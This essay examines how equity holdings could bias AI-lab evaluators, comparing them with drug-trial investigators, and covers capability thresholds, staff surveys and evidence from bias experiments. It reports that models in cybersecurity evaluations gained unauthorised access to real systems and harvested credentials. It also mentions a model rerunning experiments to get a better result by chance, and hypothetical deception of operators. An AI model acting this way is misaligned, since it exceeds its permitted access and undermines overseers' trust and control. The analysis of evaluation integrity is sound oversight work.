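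The reply does show that the medical exemption makes sense for AI labs only with the scrutiny that justifies it. The FDA exempts drug company employees from disclosing their financial details because it says it will examine their data especially closely. If nobody outside an AI company examines its evaluators' work that closely, there is no such reason to set their equity aside. A disclosure form would be a poor substitute for that scrutiny, since it would mostly confirm what readers already assume. The scrutiny is the part of the medical system worth copying, and it comes from several places.

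### The checks on company staff in a drug trial

Company employees who own stock often work on drug trials, and medicine mostly deals with this by giving some of the work to other people. When companies told the FDA in the 1990s that good study design and inspections made disclosure unnecessary, the agency replied that these measures were critical but that none was enough alone.

Most of the data in a drug trial come from doctors who don't work for the sponsor, often at many hospitals. The FDA's 2025 notice estimates that each new drug application involves 3 to 100 investigators. When there are many, a single biased investigator can do only limited damage, and the company's own staff don't decide whether a patient has improved. But the sponsor hires the investigators, and the National Academies' *Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* describes trials in which they lacked full access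 to the data and depended almost entirely on company statisticians. Some journals responded by refusing to publish industry-funded studies unless academics or government employees with no link to the sponsor had repeated the analysis.

Sponsors monitor trial sites to check that they follow the protocol and report their data accurately. This protects the company from a careless or dishonest doctor, but the monitors work for the sponsor, so it offers little protection against the company's own bias. The FDA's inspectors are independent, but they inspected only about 1 per cent of sites between 2000 and 2005, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Report of FDA's Oversight of Clinical Trials*. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration inspections of clinical investigators* (2014) reports that of 9,481 inspections from 1977 to 2009, 88 per cent were data audits.

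If a data monitoring committee reviews the interim results and can recommend stopping a harmful trial, the sponsor's staff can stay blinded until the end. That makes it harder for them to adjust the trial to suit the results, though less so if the committee is not independent of the sponsor.

FDA specialists in medicine, statistics, pharmacology and chemistry review the company's application and do their own analysis. This is the most direct check on the company's analysts, because the agency sees evidence that other readers don't. The National Academies cite studies that compared what companies gave regulators with what they later published about the same trials. The published versions added favourable outcomes and left out unfavourable ones. More than half of the trials that companies had submitted in support of approved drugs were still unpublished five years after approval. A reviewer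 with the full application could correct for this, which journal readers had no way to do.

Before 2026, AI had partial counterparts to some of these checks, nearly all of them voluntary.

| Check in a drug trial | Nearest AI counterpart before 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside trial sites | Partial: METR, a research nonprofit, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested some models before release, with the developers' agreement |
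| Site monitoring and inspection | None as a routine: no outside body regularly compared a company's reported scores with its test records |
| Independent data monitoring committee | None outside the companies: from September 2024 a committee of OpenAI's board could delay a release |
| Regulator's own analysis | No regulator had to approve a model: METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025 by arrangement with the company |

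The partial counterparts were also weaker than their medical equivalents. Outside testers' results usually supplemented the company's own, whereas a drug company can't normally win approval without the data from its outside sites. The board committee could stop a release, but its members were directors of the company whose model they were judging. METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning but couldn't block anything.

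Suppose a drug company's statistician and an AI lab's evaluator held equally valuable stakes in their employers before 2026 and were equally inclined to favour them. The statistician would have been analysing data that outside doctors had collected, for a regulator that could redo the analysis. The evaluator might have produced the data herself, and her colleagues might have been the only people to check it. The same bias would therefore have been more likely to affect the final decision at the AI company. Outside checks on AI companies have grown since then.

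## How much does one evaluation change an evaluator's wealth, and in which direction?

Owning stock gives an evaluator a reason to distort a finding only if the finding can change the stock's value. To list on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Anthropic had to publish how much equity it had promised its staff, which makes it possible to estimate the sums involved.

### What staff hold

A company selling shares to the US public for the first time must publish a prospectus describing its finances, ownership and risks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic's final prospectus lists 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares once an employee has stayed long enough, and options on about 1.77 billion shares. Anthropic (2026) set the offering price at $83 a share. At that price the two pools are worth $232.5 billion,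 or about $43.9 million for each of its roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September.

That is a gross figure. Staff would have to pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, about $5.2 billion in all, and would also owe tax. None of the restricted stock units, worth about $85 billion, had yet met the length-of-service condition. But the two pools leave out any shares that staff already own outright.

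The typical employee probably holds much less than the mean, because early staff hold so much. The prospectus gives only totals, so every figure about individuals is an estimate. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Hill.com's estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO* (Fore, 2026) gives CNBC's figure of at least 400 above $100 million.

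If 2,800 of the 5,300 employees each hold more than $10 million, the median holding is a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the mean. Since 2,800 is the top of the estimate, the true median may be lower. There seem to be no published figures for evaluators alone, but $10 million is a reasonable holding to assume. It is 200 times the $50,000 threshold above which the FDA requires disclosure of an outside investigator's publicly traded shares.

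Press reports disagree about the company's total value. Fore put it at $1.5 trillion at the offering price. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, even though the shares had risen 17 per cent to about $97. The reporters probably counted different numbers of shares, since the first figure implies about 18 billion and the second about 13 billion. This doesn't affect the staff figures, which come from the share counts in the prospectus.

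OpenAI doesn't have to publish such counts until it lists, which it plans to do in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Even without a listing, its current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Google DeepMind staff receive part of their pay in shares of its parent company, Alphabet, which also owns Google's search, advertising and cloud businesses. Alphabet doesn't report DeepMind staff's holdings separately.

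### What one finding is worth

A simple model multiplies three numbers:

change in wealth = holding × change in the chance of a delayed or blocked release × proportional effect on the share price

Suppose an evaluator holds $10 million of Anthropic stock and has to judge whether a new model has reached a capability threshold. If a "yes" would raise the chance of a delay by 20 percentage points, and a delay would cut the share price by 5 per cent, a "yes" would cost her $100,000 on average ($10 million × 0.20 × 0.05).

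Both assumptions are guesses, but the second can be roughly compared with an actual market reaction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, noted that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's valuation by about 4 per cent in October on news that its revenue growth had slowed. Assuming a 5 per cent fall means assuming that the delay of an important model is slightly worse than a disappointing quarter. The cost to the evaluator drops to $10,000 if the chance of a delay shifts by 5 points and the fall is 2 per cent, and rises to $750,000 if those figures are 50 points and 15 per cent.

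The loss is proportional to the holding. Under the first set of assumptions, an early employee with $100 million would lose $1 million. Dario Amodei, who as chief executive helps decide whether to release a model, would lose $199 million on paper from the same finding. That figure uses an estimate, cited by Fore, that his stake was worth about $19.9 billion at the offering price, though he has pledged to give most of it away.

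On these assumptions, her stock gives her the same incentive as a $100,000 bonus from the company for every model she judges to be below a threshold. Most people would call such a bonus a serious conflict of interest. The $100,000 may look trivial next to the $1.7 million that her $10 million in stock gained on the first day of trading, but unlike that gain, it depends on a finding that she partly controls.

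She also can't remove this exposure quickly by selling her stock. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35 per cent after the company announces its 2026 earnings. Until then, most of an evaluator's holding stays exposed to what she and her colleagues find. Someone who plans to sell as soon as the rules allow has a particular reason to want good news just before that date.

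### The same sum for a drug trial

Researchers use event studies to estimate how trial results affect share prices. These studies measure how far a price moves around an announcement beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh, Rocafort and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to 13,807 trials from 2000 to 2020. The size of the movement depended more on the type of company, such as a young biotechnology firm or a large drug maker, than on the disease, the phase of the trial or even its outcome.

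Large companies' share prices move little after trial results. *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* (Hwang, 2013) found that they rose by about 1 per cent on average after good results and fell by about 2 per cent after bad ones. But a company that depends on a single drug can lose most of its value in a day. Shares in Axovant Sciences, which depended almost entirely on one Alzheimer's treatment, fell by about three-quarters in September 2017 when the drug failed in a late-stage trial.

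The table applies the same model to these falls, keeping the $10 million holding and the 20-point shift and changing only the effect on the share price.

| Where the $10 million is | Assumed fall in the share price | Average cost of an unwelcome finding |
|---|---|---|
| One-drug company | 75% | $1.5 million |
| Anthropic | 5% | $100,000 |
| Large drug company | 2% | $40,000 |
| Alphabet | 1% | $20,000 |

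The Alphabet figure is a guess based on how much of the company's income comes from other businesses. If it is roughly right, a Google DeepMind evaluator is in about the same position as an investigator who owns shares in a large drug company, and an Anthropic evaluator falls between the two kinds of drug investigator.

However, few outside investigators own $10 million of stock in a company whose product they test. To have as much money at stake in one result as the Anthropic evaluator, an investigator would need about $670,000 of stock in the one-drug company or $25 million in the large one. An investigator with $50,000 of stock in the one-drug company has only $7,500 at stake. Each finding has a fairly modest effect on Anthropic's share price, so the evaluator's incentive is strong mainly because she owns so much stock.

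The best-known medical case involved a stake of similar size. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, died in 1999, and his death drew attention to investigators' finances. James Wilson, who directed the institute that ran the trial, had founded Genovo, a small company with rights to the institute's discoveries, and still owned part of it. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, press reports valued his share at about $13.5 million. If a failed trial would have wiped out three-quarters of that, a 20-point rise in the chance of failure would have lowered the share's expected value by about $2 million.

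Genovo is an imperfect example of a one-product company. It was sold the year after Gelsinger died in a trial, so even his death had not made the company worthless. Its value depended on a way of delivering genes into the body that might have treated several diseases, much as an AI company's value depends on a line of models rather than a single one.

### When every colleague owns the stock

Equity in a whole company has two opposite effects on the risk of bias. The first is to make bias less likely, because one finding about one new model changes each person's wealth by only a small percentage. A failed trial often ends a drug, but delaying a model may only postpone its revenue, and the company keeps selling its older models in the meantime. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from models it had already released.

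The second effect weakens the AI company's internal checks, because the colleagues who review an evaluator's report are likely to own the same stock. In a hospital, the colleagues of an investigator who owns stock usually have nothing to gain from the result and can correct her.

If owning stock makes each reviewer somewhat more lenient, a group of reviewers can let through many more errors. Suppose an evaluator wrongly reports that a model is below a threshold, and three colleagues review the report independently. If each has a 50 per cent chance of objecting, all three let the error through one time in eight. If owning stock lowers that chance to 30 per cent, they let it through about one time in three, which is nearly three times as often.

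An unwelcome finding also reduces colleagues' wealth. Under the assumptions in which the evaluator loses $100,000, the whole staff pool loses an average of $2.3 billion in value. She knows that the finding will cost nearly everyone she works with money, and she can feel that pressure even if nobody mentions it. An outside investigator who reports that a drug has failed doesn't usually make her own department poorer.

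The two effects are connected, because owning stock can make reviewers lenient only if the finding matters to them financially. If a finding would change each reviewer's wealth by $10,000, shared ownership should have little effect on their reviews, at least if they already have millions. At $750,000 each, it could have a considerable effect. Shared ownership is therefore most dangerous for the few findings that could seriously delay an important model, which are also the ones where a company most needs someone to object.

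### A safety delay that raised the share price

All these sums are based on the assumption that a delay lowers the share price, but Anthropic's shares rose after its first delay as a listed company. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values) and to protect its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company had also postponed some product launches. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. This made an employee with $10 million of stock about $700,000 richer.

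This case does not show that investors reward delays in general. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, so investors had learned of a precaution, not a fault. They may also have known about part of the delay already. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it put off training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, which may have been an earlier stage of the same delay.

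Rumours had also spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hasn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown. But if investors believed the rumours, the shares may have risen partly because of a dangerous capability, despite the delay.

The model leaves this possibility out. It counts what a finding does to the release but not what investors learn about the product, so it needs another term:

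change in wealth = holding × (effect of the news itself + change in the chance of a delay × effect of a delay)

In the first example, the expected loss from delay was 1 per cent of the holding (0.20 × 0.05). Suppose the evaluator finds that the model is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, and that this news alone would raise the share price by 3 per cent. She then expects a net gain of 2 per cent, or $200,000, from reporting it. If the news would raise the price by only 0.5 per cent, she expects a net loss of $50,000. She has a financial incentive to report the finding only if the expected gain from the news exceeds the expected loss from delay.

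In AI, the dangerous ability is often the same one that customers pay for. A model that can find unknown security flaws is useful both to attackers and to a company that wants to fix the flaws first. Drug trials have no close equivalent. Investigators who own stock want the drug to work and its side effects to be mild, because a side effect such as liver damage doesn't make a drug more attractive to buyers.

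### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its most prominent warning about one of its own models in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It refused to release the model generally, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. By warning the public, Anthropic also told potential customers that it had built an unusually powerful model.

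People suspected AI companies of exaggerating danger for their own benefit well before this. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) described what she called a cynical interpretation, in which industry leaders overstate the risks so that they appear to be the only people who can deal with them. On that interpretation, they gain influence over regulators, not sales. Most of her article concerns the opposite worry, that companies have become secretive about their results and may play down the risks they find, as tobacco companies did. A company could do both by publicising the dangers that make its products look powerful and keeping quiet about the rest.

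In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined whether the warning was justified. From the public evidence, it found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. So the danger was not a marketing invention, although the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

A warning can be both true and profitable. Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting the model in April, but only for about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. A company that cared only about safety might have restricted the model, and so might one that cared only about its reputation for powerful models. We can't tell from the episode which motive the company had, and it is not evidence that any evaluator exaggerated. It does show that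 a finding of danger need not be against a shareholder's interests.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's conclusion that its model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Mowshowitz includes Astra's strength among the reasons Anthropic lost ground to its rivals in the third quarter. If customers were choosing Astra for its ability, a finding that it was the most capable hacker OpenAI had built may not have lowered the company's value. In that case, the conclusion is weaker evidence that evaluators will report findings that cost them money.

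### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in the version filed in October, presents safety as part of the company's identity and also as something that could reduce its profits. On the first page, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form it calls consistent with its commitment to safety. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of other people its conduct affects. Anthropic also tells investors that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

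Anthropic lists the costs among its risk factors, the section where a company describes what might go wrong. EconoTimes reported Anthropic's warning that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors' and affect its revenue, and that its public duties could conflict with its financial performance. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights the opposing pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the most capable models, and that their abilities may advance faster than it can develop and test the matching safeguards.

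A company can lose customers by acting on its principles, as happened in Anthropic's dispute with the US government. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow certain uses, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or avoid its products. But the dispute was about how the government could use the models, and it did not start because of an evaluation.

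Risk factors are poor evidence of what a company expects. Lawyers include them partly because investors can sue over a danger the company failed to mention, so listing too many is safer. Mowshowitz, however, complained that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in the document in order to sound like a normal business.

Investors had been told that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the shares still opened 34 per cent above the offering price. General warnings about the technology seem to have little effect on a company's share price. A specific finding, such as proof that a model already in use deceives its operators, could have a larger effect.

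### The sign of each finding

Equity can therefore encourage an evaluator to overstate or understate a danger, depending on what she has found. No event studies exist for AI evaluations, so the signs in this table are judgments about what investors would probably do.

| Finding | Likely effect on the share price | What equity rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ability to find and exploit security flaws | Uncertain, often up | Announcing it, if vetted customers can still buy the model |
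| Ability to automate AI research | Probably up, unless it leads to new restrictions | Announcing it |
| Serious help with biological weapons | Probably down | Placing the model below the threshold |
| Safeguards that fail | Down | Concluding that the safeguards are good enough |
| Misaligned behaviour | Down | Treating it as a harmless mistake |
| Less ability than expected | Down | Testing harder until the ability appears |

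Automating AI research has perhaps the strongest commercial appeal. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic mainly plans to use its models to build better ones, and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Investors would see a finding that a model had reached the threshold for AI research as evidence that the plan was working. The finding might also lead to unwelcome limits. Nolan reports that Amodei himself has called for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help to develop the next one.

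Biology is different because the dangerous part of the ability has no lawful customers. Drug companies will pay for a model that understands viruses, but not for one that helps a novice make a weapon. Safeguards against weapon-making may also block some legitimate drug research, which would make the finding cost the lab more money.

Failed safeguards and misaligned behaviour offer almost no benefit to a shareholder. They suggest that the product is defective, may oblige the company to fix or withdraw it, and don't make it more useful. The comparison with drug trials works best for these findings, since an investigator who owns stock has the same kind of reason to overlook a side effect.

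The last row is about the effort evaluators put into elicitation. Equity gives them a strong incentive to elicit an ability that would impress customers, and a much weaker one when the ability would only lead to more safeguards. If a company tested coding ability far more thoroughly than help with biological weapons, that would be a reason for suspicion, although coding tests are also easier to run.

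One event can fit more than one row. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. On that account, the incident shows strong cyber capability and poor containment, but not misalignment. A shareholder would prefer this account, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to want someone without stock to look at the same records.

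### Shareholders also lose from a disaster

Equity does give evaluators one good reason to report bad news, because a hidden fault may come out later and cost the company more. Suppose that understating a hazard saves the evaluator the expected 1 per cent loss from a delay, and that a serious incident would cut the share price by 40 per cent. She then gains by understating the hazard only if doing so adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of such an incident. An added 1 point would cost her 0.4 per cent on average, and an added 5 points would cost her 2 per cent.

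This restraint is strongest for faults that would show up soon and that people could trace to the company, such as a safeguard that users will break within a week of release. It is weaker if the evaluator expects to sell her shares before the fault shows up, or if investigators could never establish which company's model was involved.

It also fails for the largest harms, because a shareholder can lose no more than her shares are worth. According to Nolan's account of the risk factors, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Most of the damage would fall on people who own no stock in the company, so even an evaluator who calculated her own losses perfectly would give that damage too little weight.

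## Do unclear findings about dangerous capabilities leave more room for bias than a trial endpoint?

An evaluator who owns shares can lean towards the finding that would raise their value only where the evidence leaves her a choice. A drug trial leaves little choice at the last step. Suppose 1,000 patients take a heart drug, another 1,000 take a placebo, and the endpoint is death within a year. If 100 patients die on the drug and 130 on the placebo, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that if the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in a hundred. That is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the trial has succeeded. With 125 deaths on the placebo, the p-value would be about 0.08 and the trial would have failed, even if an investigator who owned stock hoped for a different result.

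Under the test, any doubt also counts against the company, because the starting assumption is that the drug does nothing and an unclear result is not enough to reject it.

### How companies word their thresholds

Unlike a trial endpoint, a capability threshold doesn't specify a final measurement. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asked whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". None of the three companies names a test score above which the help counts as significant, and nobody can run an experiment that measures the expected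 harm directly.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research looks more numerical. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model can meet it by replacing the company's research staff at up to five times their cost, or by doubling the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). But evaluators still have to make a rough estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and decide whether automation or something else, such as more staff or computing power, caused the change.

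Evaluators also use judgment earlier, starting when they choose the tests. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model passed nearly all the levels the company had set on its automated research tasks. These tasks could show that a model was safely below the threshold if it failed them, but passing proved little, so Anthropic stopped using the results in its decision and had to choose other evidence.

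The effort put into elicitation can change a score substantially. One of those tasks is to make a piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours. The same model was therefore just below the eight-hour threshold with the standard scaffold and well above the 40-hour threshold with the experimental one.

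Comparisons with people also leave room for judgment. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on designing RNA sequences and compared it with 57 people from the biology job market. It set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of their scores and their best score, and the model's average over eight attempts passed only the first. But an attacker who could recognise a good design would keep the best of the eight, so someone could argue for using either the best attempt or the average, depending on the finding they wanted.

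The last step, estimating real-world harm from a score, is the least settled. Mythos Preview could design DNA fragments that assembled correctly or fragments that evaded DNA suppliers' screening, but it could not reliably design fragments that did both. Somebody has to judge how much that would hinder a real attacker. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on how to make such estimates. Engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

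Even a score in a range that suggests danger may not lead to a clear finding. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models. Both are good reasons, but an investigator whose trial missed its endpoint would also want to point out flaws in the trial.

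### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence about its models' AI research ability since at least May 2025, when it assessed the Claude 4 models. The survey mattered most in February 2026, in the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A model met the threshold at the time if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic could once rule this out when a model scored below certain levels on automated tests, but Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could do the job.

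According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the key question for the employees was whether Opus 4.6 could serve as a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools and scaffold. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 per cent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 45 per cent, Anthropic could have reported the same result.

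Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. However, one of the five never answered the question directly. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no usable answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report to make this clear.

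Checking only the high answers biases the total even if every conversation is honest. Suppose one answer in five, high or low, came from misreading the question. Anthropic would correct one mistaken high answer by contacting the five people who gave high answers, but about two mistaken low answers among the other 11 would remain. Clinical investigators would make the same error if they rechecked the cause of death only for patients who died on the new drug. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It also thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk.

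The respondents also knew what depended on their answers. The survey's title included the safety level at stake, and its first line described the survey as one of the main inputs to the decision. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. In a trial, blinding is meant to keep this sort of information from the people who assess outcomes.

As employees, most of the 16 probably held Anthropic equity too, which gave them a financial stake in the finding they were supplying evidence for. It is harder to say which finding would have made them more money. Investors might have welcomed news that a model could do a researcher's job. But under the policy at the time, that finding would have required Anthropic to write a formal case explaining how it had contained the risks. According to GovAI, Anthropic itself argued that the old policy gave it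 an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause.

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50 per cent chance of having one after three months of work on the scaffold. This time Anthropic published the unrevised answers without following up with respondents, though it said it expected the numbers to fall if it did. This was a more transparent way to report the survey, but the survey still seems a poor instrument. Five of 16 people (31 per cent) had initially given high answers for Opus 4.6, compared with four or five of 18 (22 to 28 per cent) for Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. Staff may expect more of a junior researcher as models improve, or the samples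 may be too small to detect the change.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer based the April decision mainly on what the company called a qualitative judgment, not on the survey. That judgment drew on conversations with staff and on how research was going. The company acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this, and published examples of the model's failures instead. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeating identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance. These examples make the judgment more believable, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate the model's limits, so they don't show how often the model worked as well as a researcher.

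By September 2026, Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5.1 had separate parts on how much AI was speeding up research, the trend in capabilities across models, and outside testing, but none on a staff survey. It still compared the model's shortcomings with the work of human researchers.

### Does vagueness make people more self-serving?

Experiments on self-serving judgment give some reason to think evaluators' interests would affect how they read unclear evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of students negotiate over a lawsuit. One played an injured motorcyclist and the other the driver he was suing for $100,000. Both read the same file from a real Texas case, and each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for guessing within $5,000. When the students knew their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists'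 guesses averaged $18,555 more than the drivers', and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was $6,936 and 6 per cent failed to settle.

The students were probably not exaggerating on purpose, because the bonus gave both sides a reason to be accurate and failing to settle cost them money. Knowing their side before they read the file seems to have changed what they noticed in it, and lab evaluators always know their side before they look at the results.

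In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), participants played the role of auditors and valued a company on behalf of its buyer or its seller. They then gave a private estimate and earned money for coming close to the view of impartial experts, but their private estimates still favoured their clients. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study in which 139 professional auditors judged whether five ambiguous pieces of accounting followed the rules. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average about 30 per cent more likely to approve the accounting than those who imagined working for another firm that did business with the company.

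These researchers used only unclear material, so their results show that people's interests influence how they read ambiguous evidence, but not that more ambiguity produces more bias. *Self-Serving Interpretations of Ambiguity in Other-Regarding Behavior* (Haisley and Weber, 2010) varied the ambiguity. Participants could choose an option that paid them more and left another person with a lottery. They chose it more often when they did not know the lottery's odds than when they did.

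Writing thresholds more precisely may not reduce this bias. *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1995) found that tax advisers with a reason to please a client interpreted a vague standard loosely. Given a stricter, numerical standard, advisers instead interpreted the evidence more generously, and their recommendations stayed about as aggressive. If evaluators behave the same way, replacing "significantly help" with a number would achieve little while they still controlled the tests, the scaffold and the baseline. None of these experiments involved specialists who know that colleagues will criticise their work, so the size of the effect may be quite different inside an AI company.

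### Trials are less tidy than their endpoints

A trial endpoint constrains investigators only if it stays fixed, and many endpoints change. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,238 completed trials with posted results. In 95 per cent of them, the primary outcome on the register differed from the original entry, and most of the changes came after the trial had ended. Trials with a late change had 1.53 times the odds of a statistically significant primary outcome (interval 1.12 to 2.10).

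That is weaker evidence of manipulation than it sounds, because some of the changes were probably corrections of spelling or wording, and the researchers did not check whether the altered outcome was the significant one. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) looked more closely, comparing the protocols of 102 Danish trials with the published articles. In 62 per cent of the trials, investigators had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

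AI companies revise their thresholds as well, though Anthropic publishes its changes and the reasons for them in a changelog. It dropped the entry-level researcher threshold on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after concluding that Opus 4.6 did not meet it. In April, one respondent thought that Mythos Preview could already replace such a researcher, but the answer no longer bore directly on the threshold in force. In July, Anthropic revised the new threshold so that a model would not meet it if AI was dramatically speeding up research but other factors were slowing progress enough to keep the overall rate steady. The company explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize". This explanation is plausible, but a drug company that changed its endpoint partway through a trial would have trouble persuading the FDA with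 a similar one.

Choosing the baseline for measuring how much an AI model helps is like choosing the comparator in a drug trial. If a company compared each new model with rivals' latest models, the added danger would nearly always look small. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for novel weapons by using a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those of 2023. OpenAI uses an even stricter baseline of 2021.

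The closest medical counterpart to a dangerous-capability finding, however, is a finding about side effects. Investigators usually can't name every possible harm in advance, so they record whatever patients report and judge whether the drug caused it. Chan and colleagues found that 65 per cent of harm outcomes and 50 per cent of benefit outcomes per trial were incompletely reported. Trials are also too small to settle questions about rare harms. If a drug doubles the risk of liver failure from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would produce on average one case without the drug and two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

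Doubt about whether a drug works hurts the company selling it, but doubt about whether it causes a rare harm often helps the company, because the drug goes on sale while that question is still open. AI evaluations are mostly about harm, so they leave much more room for bias than a trial's endpoint, but perhaps not much more than its safety data.

### When doubt counts as danger

A company can reverse the effect of doubt by applying safeguards whenever it cannot rule a danger out. Suppose the threshold for safeguards is 50 on some scale of danger, and the evidence places a model between 30 and 60. If safeguards apply only once the company has shown that the model exceeds 50, they don't apply to this model, and a biased evaluator can keep it that way by leaving the evidence vague. If they apply unless the company has shown that the model is below 50, the evaluator can avoid them only with evidence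 that lowers the top of the range by more than 10 points.

Anthropic followed the second rule in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month required stronger protections against misuse and theft, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that was not "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. According to a summary of the *System card* for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with biological weapons. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with the stronger protections and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with the ordinary ones. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

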